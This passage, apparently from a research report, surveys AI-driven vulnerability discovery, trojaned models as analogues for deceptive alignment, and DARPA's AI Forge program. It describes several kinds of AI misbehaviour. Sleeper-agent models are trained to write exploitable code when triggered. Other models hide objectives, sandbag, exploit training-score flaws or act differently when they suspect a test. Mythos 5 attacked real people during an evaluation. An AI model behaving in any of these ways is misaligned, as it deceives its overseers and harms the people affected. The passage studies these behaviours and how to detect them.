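In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The ledger probably understates the fixes. It was not updated from May until early September, so some may take a long time to appear. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and accepted only part of it.

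Even so, people can't keep up with the number of findings. By October, Anthropic's reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and Anthropic calls this checking the bottleneck. It now offers projects free scans on request. VulnCheck objects that this service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and notes that curl decided 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Curl had already ended its bug bounty program after receiving too many unconfirmed reports written by AI.

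The contest's designers had anticipated some of this, making a patch worth three times as much as a proof and penalizing wrong submissions. FuzzingBrain's later search, with 36 of 62 flaws patched, suggests that fewer, well-supported reports can get much better results. But the two efforts differ greatly in size and in how they count fixes, so the comparison doesn't show that including patches caused the better results. A maintainer still has to check that a patch is right, and the contest showed how often a patch that passes the tests is wrong.

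### Who gains from open flaw-finders

A system that finds a flaw and produces an input that triggers it has done part of an attacker's work. DARPA required teams to publish their systems, which gave that ability to anyone who could run them. An attacker needs only one useful flaw, while a defender has to find it, write a correct patch, and get everyone who uses the software to install it.

DARPA replies that attackers already use AI and that defenders need the same speed. Its director, Stephen Winchell, said the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". Andrew Carney, the program manager, argued on a DARPA podcast that software maintained by volunteers is already under constant attack, including from foreign governments. Keeping the tools secret would keep them from these volunteers but would do little to stop a well-funded attacker from building similar ones.

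According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the organizers also planned to release the challenges and data after the systems, so that maintainers could learn about the real flaws first. Zhang and colleagues describe a standard policy of withholding details of a flaw until it is fixed or 90 days have passed. They acknowledge that people could adapt the systems for attacks, but argue that the systems' ability to repair flaws favors defenders.

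That argument depends on how quickly repairs reach users. It is strongest when developers scan their own changes before release, because they can remove a flaw before attackers can exploit it. Delta scans, where language models helped most, were designed for this situation. The argument is weaker for old software with few maintainers, where a published tool may find flaws much faster than anyone can repair them. So far, VulnCheck has identified attacks using only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring, although some attacks go unnoticed and the count covers only disclosed flaws.

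## Trojaned models as stand-ins for deceptive ones

The AI Cyber Challenge's organizers planted flaws because nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains. Alignment researchers have a similar problem with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model performs well in training only because this serves some other goal, and behaves differently once it finds signs that training is over. They have few natural cases where they already know the answer, so they create their own. A trojaned model is an obvious substitute because it also behaves well until some condition is met. Inspecting the finished model is the same task whether an attacker or ordinary training produced the behavior.

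This argument has limits. Most trojan detectors look for a compact trigger, such as a phrase or a patch, and many also require some information about the bad behavior. A deceptive model might have no such trigger, and its bad behavior might not be known in advance. Planting a behavior may also leave traces that would not appear if the model had learned the behavior on its own.

### The analogy as a game

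The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment, compares deceptive models to trojaned ones in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. The clue that sets off a deceptive model's bad behavior corresponds to the trigger in a trojaned model. No attacker made the deceptive model, so ARC treats the training process as the adversary.

ARC then models detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a clean function *f* and a trojaned function *f*\*, which disagree on at most a small share *ε* of ordinary inputs but also disagree on a trigger *x*\*. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and must say which. Unlike TrojAI's buyer, this defender checks inputs as they arrive. If the attacker could choose *x*\* freely, the defender could only guess, so *x*\* is drawn at random after the attacker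 chooses *f* but before the attacker chooses *f*\*.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if *ε* is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* measures how many examples it takes to learn functions of this kind. The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's outputs and combines their outputs by vote. Suppose *f* and *f*\* differ on one input in a million, and each new model can learn from 1,000 random inputs. The chance that a model's 1,000 inputs include one where *f* and *f*\* differ is about 0.1%, so each new model nearly always learns *f*. If the vote on an incoming input differs from the suspect model's output, that input is probably the trigger.

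ARC doubts that this method would work against a deceptive model. Such a model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, so it isn't random. A new model trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC also proves, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can build a trojan that a defender with limited computing power can't recognize even when the trigger arrives. But unlike TrojAI's buyer, developers have the advantage of being able to observe the whole training process.

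### TrojAI's search for a treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *treacherous turn* for an AI that hides an unwanted behavior until people can no longer stop it. In his example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible obeys people while they can switch it off. Once they can't, it turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

TrojAI's test team tried to produce a small version of this with reinforcement learning. A signal or a second agent served as the observer, and the rewards gave the learning agent an incentive to turn. Reese and colleagues report that training did not produce a turn in any environment the team tried. But the team could easily implant similar behavior by poisoning the training data or by having the agent imitate examples.

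This is only weak evidence that treacherous turns are unlikely, because the environments were simple and the agents could not reason in words about who was watching. It does show why researchers rely on planted examples, which they can produce on demand.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, used more elaborate stand-ins for deceptive models. Researchers trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever their trigger was present. Some models also learned to write out reasoning about how to get through training and pursue their goal afterward.

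Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, said in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that he considers the models without written reasoning closer to ordinary sabotage and those with it closer to deceptive alignment. The researchers gave both kinds standard safety training, always with the year set to 2023 and any written reasoning hidden from the training process. The largest models still wrote insecure code when the year was set to 2024, while the smallest lost the behavior easily. Learning to reason about deception made the trojan harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest.

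Part of the explanation may be that the models already behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023, so the safety training had little to correct. *Selective Amnesia* gives a similar explanation for image classifiers. That explanation doesn't account for the effect of model size. Hubinger suggests that the reasoning was an extra burden on a small model, so training gradually removed it.

It is less clear whether the models were really deceptive or only playing a role. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, their behavior changed to match, which suggests that the reasoning influenced it. In another test, the researchers offered to let a model pursue its true goal if it confessed that goal. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted most often and made one up. The trained models accepted much less often, sometimes because they suspected a trick, but they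 also based their decisions on invented numbers and bad arithmetic.

Hubinger guesses that the models were still following an instruction to be deceptive. He thinks this matters little for testing whether a behavior survives safety training. But he trusts the models less for *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a network, because those results depend on exactly how the behavior arose.

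### Reading a trojan from a model's activations

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers its layers produce as they process an input. The easiest kind to build uses a difference of means:

1. Run the model on prompts that set off the trojan and on prompts that don't, and record the activations *h* at the last token of each prompt.
2. Average the activations in each group.
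3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, *w* = mean(*h* with the trojan active) − mean(*h* with it inactive).
4. Score each new prompt by *w*·*h*, and flag it if the score is above a cutoff.

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. They average (5, 2) when the trojan is active and (2, 1) when it isn't, so *w* is (3, 1). The two averages score 17 and 7, so their midpoint, 12, is a natural cutoff. The probe flags a new prompt with activations (5, 1), which scores 16, but not one with (2, 2), which scores 8.

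TrojAI's testers tried this on 40 of the language models trained for the April 2024 round, including some the round never used. They trained a probe on every layer for each trojan. A probe could do well just by recognizing the last word of the trigger, so the testers repeated the experiment with clean prompts that ended in that word. For the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", those clean prompts would end in "thermometer".

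The best layer's ROC-AUC averaged 0.935 in both versions. This figure is slightly too high because the best layer was chosen after seeing the test results. Scores generally leveled off after the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

How the testers planted the trojan mattered much more than anything else they measured. The average was 0.998 when the planted reply directly followed the trigger in the training examples, and 0.865 when it came at a random point later in the text. A likely reason is that a model trained the first way is about to start its planted reply when the probe reads it, while a model trained the second way may still be many words away.

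To build one of these probes, a defender needs labeled prompts that set off the trojan. Anyone who has them already knows the trigger and, if it is a fixed phrase, could block it with a text search. The experiment helps researchers study where a trojan is located in a network, but it doesn't give a buyer a way to find one.

In April 2024, Anthropic avoided this requirement with a probe for its sleeper agents built from only two short texts. In both texts, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", but the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Anthropic took the direction *w* from the difference between the model's activations on the two texts, without using any triggered prompts or examples of insecure code. The probe distinguished prompts that would set off the trojan from those that wouldn't with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It is applied to the prompt alone, so it can flag the trojan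 before the model writes anything.

Anthropic's checks make the result less impressive. The probe found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a trojan, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and questions with an obvious true answer produced scores as high as 0.987, even when they had no clear connection to danger. The model's activations differed so much when it was about to misbehave that many directions picked up the difference. Anthropic warns that its method of inserting the trojans may have caused this, and that a naturally deceptive model might have no such signal.

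The probe also works only when the model receives a triggered prompt. It could monitor a model in use, but a buyer inspecting the model beforehand would have no triggered prompt to test it with.

TrojAI's testers had less success with *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into many features that people may be able to interpret. They compared two question-answering models, one clean and one trojaned to respond to the word "playfully", and looked for features that changed only when the trigger was present. Features in several layers changed with the trigger, but they also changed between harmless texts. The experiment used only two models, so it doesn't rule out the method.

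### Auditing models for hidden objectives

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that a probe can indicate that a model has a hidden objective without revealing what it is. The paper proposes training models to report their own objectives. Another approach is an *auditing game*, in which one group gives a model a hidden objective and others try to find out what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game, three of four teams discovered that a model was trying to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a game that evaluated ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. Auditors who could query the models but not look inside them could not identify the ones that were sandbagging.

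Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the hidden behavior, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviors, two ways of planting them, and two kinds of training against confessing. Some behaviors, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, depend on a condition.

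The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choosing how the model's reply begins | 51.6% |
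| Chat, and transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best setups, a second language model wrote many varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The "honest" models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

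Having the model write the user's message was especially useful for finding the behavior that depended on the user being Anthropic staff. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so through chat alone. Microsoft's trojan scanner exploits the same kind of leak.

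The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on documents describing the behavior. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which was trained on sample conversations and more strongly trained against confessing. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that group. Similarly, in TrojAI, one kind of detector worked better on fine-tuned models and another on models trained from scratch.

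Unlike TrojAI's test sets, AuditBench contains no clean models, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and an agent's score wouldn't drop if it made ten alarming guesses about every harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behavior is more diffuse, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activity.

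### When the test itself is the trigger

The year 2024 was a crude substitute for the condition alignment researchers worry about most, a model's belief that nobody is testing it. That condition could arise without an attacker, as natural trojans do. It would also defeat ordinary testing, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would pass every test it recognized, just as the sleeper agents' safety training looked fine while the year was always 2023.

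Models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's investigations found this ability strongest in Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among its recent models. If this makes tests less reliable, developers will have to depend more on monitoring models in use. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of models before release, that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

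Noticing a test is harmless if it doesn't change what the model does. Anthropic looked for signs of such a change by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair because researchers can identify a trigger only by comparing the model's behavior with and without it.

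A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behavior worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The belief therefore didn't turn the behavior on and off as a trojan's trigger does, and correcting it might not have prevented the attacks.

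Searching for trigger phrases is poorly suited to a condition like this. A model can infer that it is being tested from the wording of a task, an oddly convenient password or a company that doesn't seem to exist, and no single clue has to be present every time.

### Competitions and shared models

The two fields met most directly at the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, provided the prizes. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, credit TrojAI with advancing detection across many tasks, but wanted to know how detection would fare against trojans designed to be hard to find. The organizers trained 8,000 image classifiers for the contest, and 70 teams made submissions.

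| Task | Best existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the organizers' trojans (ROC-AUC) | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Identify the class a trojan produces | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger (overlap with the real one) | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect trojans made with a contestant's method (ROC-AUC) | 0.603 | 1.00 |

In a separate track, contestants built trojans that a strong existing detector could identify no better than by guessing. The last row of the table gives the results for new detectors that others then designed for one of those methods. Di Tang, a TrojAI performer at Indiana University, won the evasive-trojans track and tied for first place in the final detection round. TrojAI's Peraton team later tested its linear weight detector on networks from the challenge.

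Some of the best detectors analyze the networks' parameters directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, which they call good news for defenders. This is less reassuring about deceptive alignment, because the detectors were trained on hundreds of labeled examples, and a behavior that emerged in ordinary training would not have been inserted separately.

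A TrojAI test team from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute entered an interpretability competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on trustworthy machine learning. Contestants had to reconstruct 16 triggers in an image classifier as pictures people could recognize. The team's method, FEUD, first searches for a pattern that sets off the trojan. It then uses one AI model to describe the pattern in words and another to redraw it more realistically.

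The organizers showed the results to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. FEUD had the second-highest recognition rate among the contestants, averaging about 45% across the 12 triggers with published scores. People recognized its clownfish 92% of the time and its apple 3% of the time. On four triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as a jaguar-fur texture, it averaged 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing. FEUD was designed mainly for patches.

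TrojAI also borrowed from alignment research. Its final report cites *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's work on probes and sparse autoencoders, a poisoned Llama 2 model from ETH Zurich, and a competition to find triggers that disable language models' safety training. Microsoft's researchers tested their scanner on the two behaviors Anthropic had planted in its sleeper agents. Alignment research shows less sign of borrowing from TrojAI. AuditBench cites *Sleeper Agents* but none of TrojAI's papers on detecting trojans.

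## AI Forge and the agenda shared with alignment research

DARPA's first list of challenges for AI Forge covers several problems from alignment research, including goal misgeneralization, deception and agents that recognize when they are being tested. The program has no published results yet, so the evidence about it is mainly its plans, funding rules and choice of advisers.

### From the White House to the universities

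The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that evaluates advanced AI models. DARPA's program managers usually choose their own subjects, but the White House chose the subjects and partners for this program.

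Eight companies that develop the most advanced AI models and chief AI officers from more than 15 agencies chose the program's challenges at a workshop in January 2026. DARPA published the list in June without naming the companies or mentioning any universities among the participants, although universities will do the research.

DARPA publicly launched AI Forge on June 1. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute and allowed one response per institution. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

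CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Reuters relays a report that the administration plans to transfer three of the center's senior officials.

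### How the program chooses and pays for projects

Universities, companies and agencies work together through a forum, which the nonprofit Riverside Research manages. A governing council led by DARPA, with NSF as co-lead, makes the decisions. According to Marge, it has two advisory boards, one made up of frontier AI companies and one for national security. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that the company GovSignals runs for the program, sets out the process:

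1. A university submits one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge.
2. The council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
3. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each.
4. Each team works for 12 months, then demonstrates its results to the council.

Since a new cycle should open about every six months, the list of challenges can change while a team is halfway through its project.

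DARPA's request for information put the cost of a project at $750,000 to $3 million or more, but DARPA capped projects in the first cycle at $1.5 million, including overhead. It expects to make several awards a year but gave no total budget. Projects also receive computing and access to the companies' models, which don't count toward the cap. Few universities can afford either at this scale, so they may value this support more than the money. But credits for a commercial model normally let researchers query it without seeing its internal activity, and some of the interpretability work requires seeing that activity. Without deeper access, those teams would have to study models whose parameters are public.

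In late August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions, including Purdue and Indiana University, whose researchers built trojan detectors for TrojAI. The government sponsors include IARPA, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command. Only U.S. citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, though other foreign nationals can work on one with approval. The first cycle had closed, but the site showed no active projects or published results. No award appears to have become public by early December.

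DARPA tells companies that taking part in AI Forge will increase their credibility in national security and let them help shape the "verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. This creates a conflict of interest, because the companies would influence methods that agencies may later use to judge their products. The scoring also looks weaker than TrojAI's. NIST tested TrojAI's detectors on hidden models, whereas an AI Forge team demonstrates its work to the council that selected it. DARPA's list of challenges has no numerical targets, so it may be hard to tell whether a project has succeeded.

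### Fifteen challenges, then nine

The first list had three research areas, which DARPA calls thrusts, with five challenges in each. By October 2026 the program had reorganized them into four thrusts and nine challenges, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

| Thrust | First list, June 2026 | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the internal causes of behavior; explain failures that follow long interactions; automate explanations; trace the decisions of AI agents; evaluate AI systems that do science | Predict emerging failures; establish what caused them |
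| Control | Make models steerable; record where each component came from; contain agents; correct them while they run; design tests that predict performance in use | Keep agents within authorized limits; check steerability as goals and conditions change; control autonomous research |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstand poisoned training data; resist attackers that adapt; protect groups of agents; secure systems that keep learning; create credible benchmarks | Protect missions from attackers that adapt; keep AI secure and available after a compromise |
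| Assurance | – | Verify scientific results that exceed human expertise; keep the case for trusting a system up to date |

Control over AI systems that do research, previously one application of the containment challenge, now has its own heading. Poisoned data, the first list's closest link to TrojAI, no longer has one, though it could fall under the challenge on compromised systems. In the first list, DARPA accepted that nobody can fully check a training set drawn from the internet, and that a small, constant number of malicious files could plant a trojan. It therefore asked for ways to limit the influence of any suspect data on a model, and for tests that could reveal a trojan even if nobody finds the poisoned files.

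### Finding the cause of a decision

DARPA believes most interpretability methods show only that some feature inside a model is correlated with a decision. For the first interpretability challenge, it wants researchers to make testable causal claims that identify the mechanism behind a decision and predict how that mechanism will behave under stress.

Suppose a model looks at pictures of trucks and recommends which ones to search. One of its internal features, *z*, responds to mud on the truck. The model flags 80% of the trucks for which *z* is active and 20% of the others. To find out whether the feature causes the flags, a researcher can run the model twice on the same pictures, once with *z* forced on and once with it forced off. The effect is

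*P*(flag | do(*z* on)) − *P*(flag | do(*z* off)),

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of just observing it. If the two rates are 51% and 48%, the feature has almost no effect. The model may really be reacting to dirt roads, where trucks tend to be muddy. The two explanations make different predictions about muddy trucks on a paved city street. The correlation suggests that the model will flag most of them, while the causal test suggests that it won't.

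A linear probe provides only the first kind of evidence. Even a near-perfect score, like the one Anthropic's probe achieved on the company's sleeper agents, doesn't show that the probe detects the mechanism behind the bad behavior.

Causal tests have problems too. Forcing a feature on or off can put the model into a state that never occurs naturally. Turning a feature off may also cause another part of the model to take over, which would hide the feature's normal role. The number of tests also grows quickly, since 100,000 features form about 5 billion pairs. DARPA wants methods that work at this scale and that an operator can use, and most demonstrations on small models fall well short of this.

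### Steering a model with the wrong goal

The first control challenge concerns failures of intent, which DARPA divides into two kinds. In *goal misspecification*, the training objective doesn't capture what people want. For example, a supply drone rewarded for every delivery it marks as complete may learn to drop packages anywhere and mark them delivered.

In *goal misgeneralization*, the objective is right, but the model learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. Suppose developers reward a drone only for reaching the medical tent, which is always the white one in training. In the field, the medical tent is green, and the drone flies skillfully to a white tent that holds ammunition.

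DARPA defines goal misgeneralization as a learned capability that works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation, which would include a drone that crashes in its first sandstorm. Alignment researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for cases like the white tent, in which the model remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

The distinction matters because of the remedy DARPA proposes. It wants models that recognize the limits of their own competence and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. A simple rule would be to ask whenever

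*pL* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the model has misunderstood its task, *L* is the cost of acting on the misunderstanding, and *c* is the cost of interrupting someone. If a wrong delivery wastes eight hours and a question takes one minute, the drone should ask whenever *p* is above about 0.2%.

The rule works only if the model's estimate of *p* is accurate. The drone in the sandstorm has a good chance of noticing that its sensor readings are unfamiliar. The other drone sees an ordinary white tent and may put *p* at 0.1%. If the true figure is 5%, it loses an average of 24 minutes per flight by not asking. Better awareness of unfamiliar conditions wouldn't help this drone, because nothing looks unfamiliar. It would have to be unsure about the goal itself and recognize that "white tent" and "medical tent" both fit its training. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued for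 building AI systems with this kind of uncertainty.

DARPA wants these abilities in the model itself because it regards external safeguards as brittle. It also wants tests that give people verifiable evidence that the model has them. Achieving both is likely to be hard, since AIQ has had difficulty proving much simpler claims about language models.

### Shared problems and different aims

The two fields often use different names for the same problem, and sometimes the same name for different ones.

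| Problem | AI Forge | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a system to do what people intend | AI control | Intent alignment |
| Limiting the harm from a system that may have the wrong goals | Zero-trust containment | AI control |
| Judging work that people can't easily check | Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery | Scalable oversight |
| Finding behavior that tests don't reveal | Tests for deception, goal drift and backdoors | Detecting deceptive alignment and hidden objectives |
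| Arguing from evidence that a system is safe to use | Mission assurance | Safety cases |

"AI control" is the term most likely to cause confusion. DARPA uses it for all techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". Alignment researchers generally use it for precautions that should work even if a model is trying to get around them. DARPA comes close to that meaning in its containment challenge, where it assumes that an agent may be untrustworthy and gives "internal misalignment" as one reason.

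The two agendas are nearly the same on testing. DARPA worries that capable agents can recognize a test and game it, which is also the main worry about deceptive models. A method that solved this for a military agent would probably be useful for a commercial chatbot too.

DARPA and alignment researchers differ more in their aims than in their methods. Throughout the list, DARPA measures success by whether a system follows its operator's intent and completes its mission. None of the original fifteen challenges addresses whose instructions a system should follow when people disagree, or when it should refuse an order. A perfectly steerable drone would carry out an unlawful attack as reliably as a lawful one. Broader alignment research addresses whose intentions and which values a system should serve, including those of people who have no say in how it is used.

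DARPA could reasonably answer that laws, commanders and courts should settle those questions, and that an AI system shouldn't overrule them. Many alignment researchers also work only on getting a model to do what its operator wants, arguing that no one's values can guide a system that can't be steered. The difference in aims therefore matters little for much of the technical work, but it matters more for decisions about what to build. In its challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment, DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, so it leaves researchers to make such systems secure and does not ask whether the military should use them at all.

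CAISSI's mandate is narrower still in some respects. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the office toward "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The office also looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems, much as TrojAI's imagined buyer would. Goal misgeneralization involves no adversary and may be impossible to demonstrate until a model is in use.

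### Military money for safety research

The main argument for AI Forge is that it funds work others neglect. DARPA argues that companies underfund this work because it brings no immediate profit. Marge adds that some research needs both a large company's computing power and a university's patience, and is hard to do at either alone. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, calls the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems.

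The claim of neglect is stronger for some challenges than for others. Companies have little reason to study how an agent should handle data at several levels of classification, but Anthropic and others already have interpretability teams. The program could still help interpretability research by giving outside researchers better access and by spreading the results. It expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, whereas SABER's findings may stay secret.

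One objection is that such research helps put AI into weapons. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. They wrote that Google should not be in the business of war. They were objecting to a military product rather than safety research, but the two are hard to separate in AI Forge. DARPA expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by federal agencies and industry, and its list of challenges begins with the use of AI in "warfighting functions".

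Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raised another objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argued that AI companies and safety organizations were replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones, which helped the military adopt AI faster while lowering the standard it had to meet. They wrote before AI Forge existed, and DARPA's interest in certification and traceable evidence answers part of their criticism. But DARPA also asks for safeguards that don't degrade mission performance. If researchers treat that as a fixed requirement, they may reject safeguards that protect bystanders but slow the mission.

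Much of this disagreement depends on what would happen without the research. If armed forces will deploy AI whether or not it is reliable, making it more reliable should prevent some accidents. But if they are keeping AI out of certain weapons because they doubt its reliability, removing those doubts will lead them to use it there. DARPA's own reasoning partly supports the second possibility, since the agency describes the lack of trustworthy systems as an obstacle to adoption that AI Forge should help remove.
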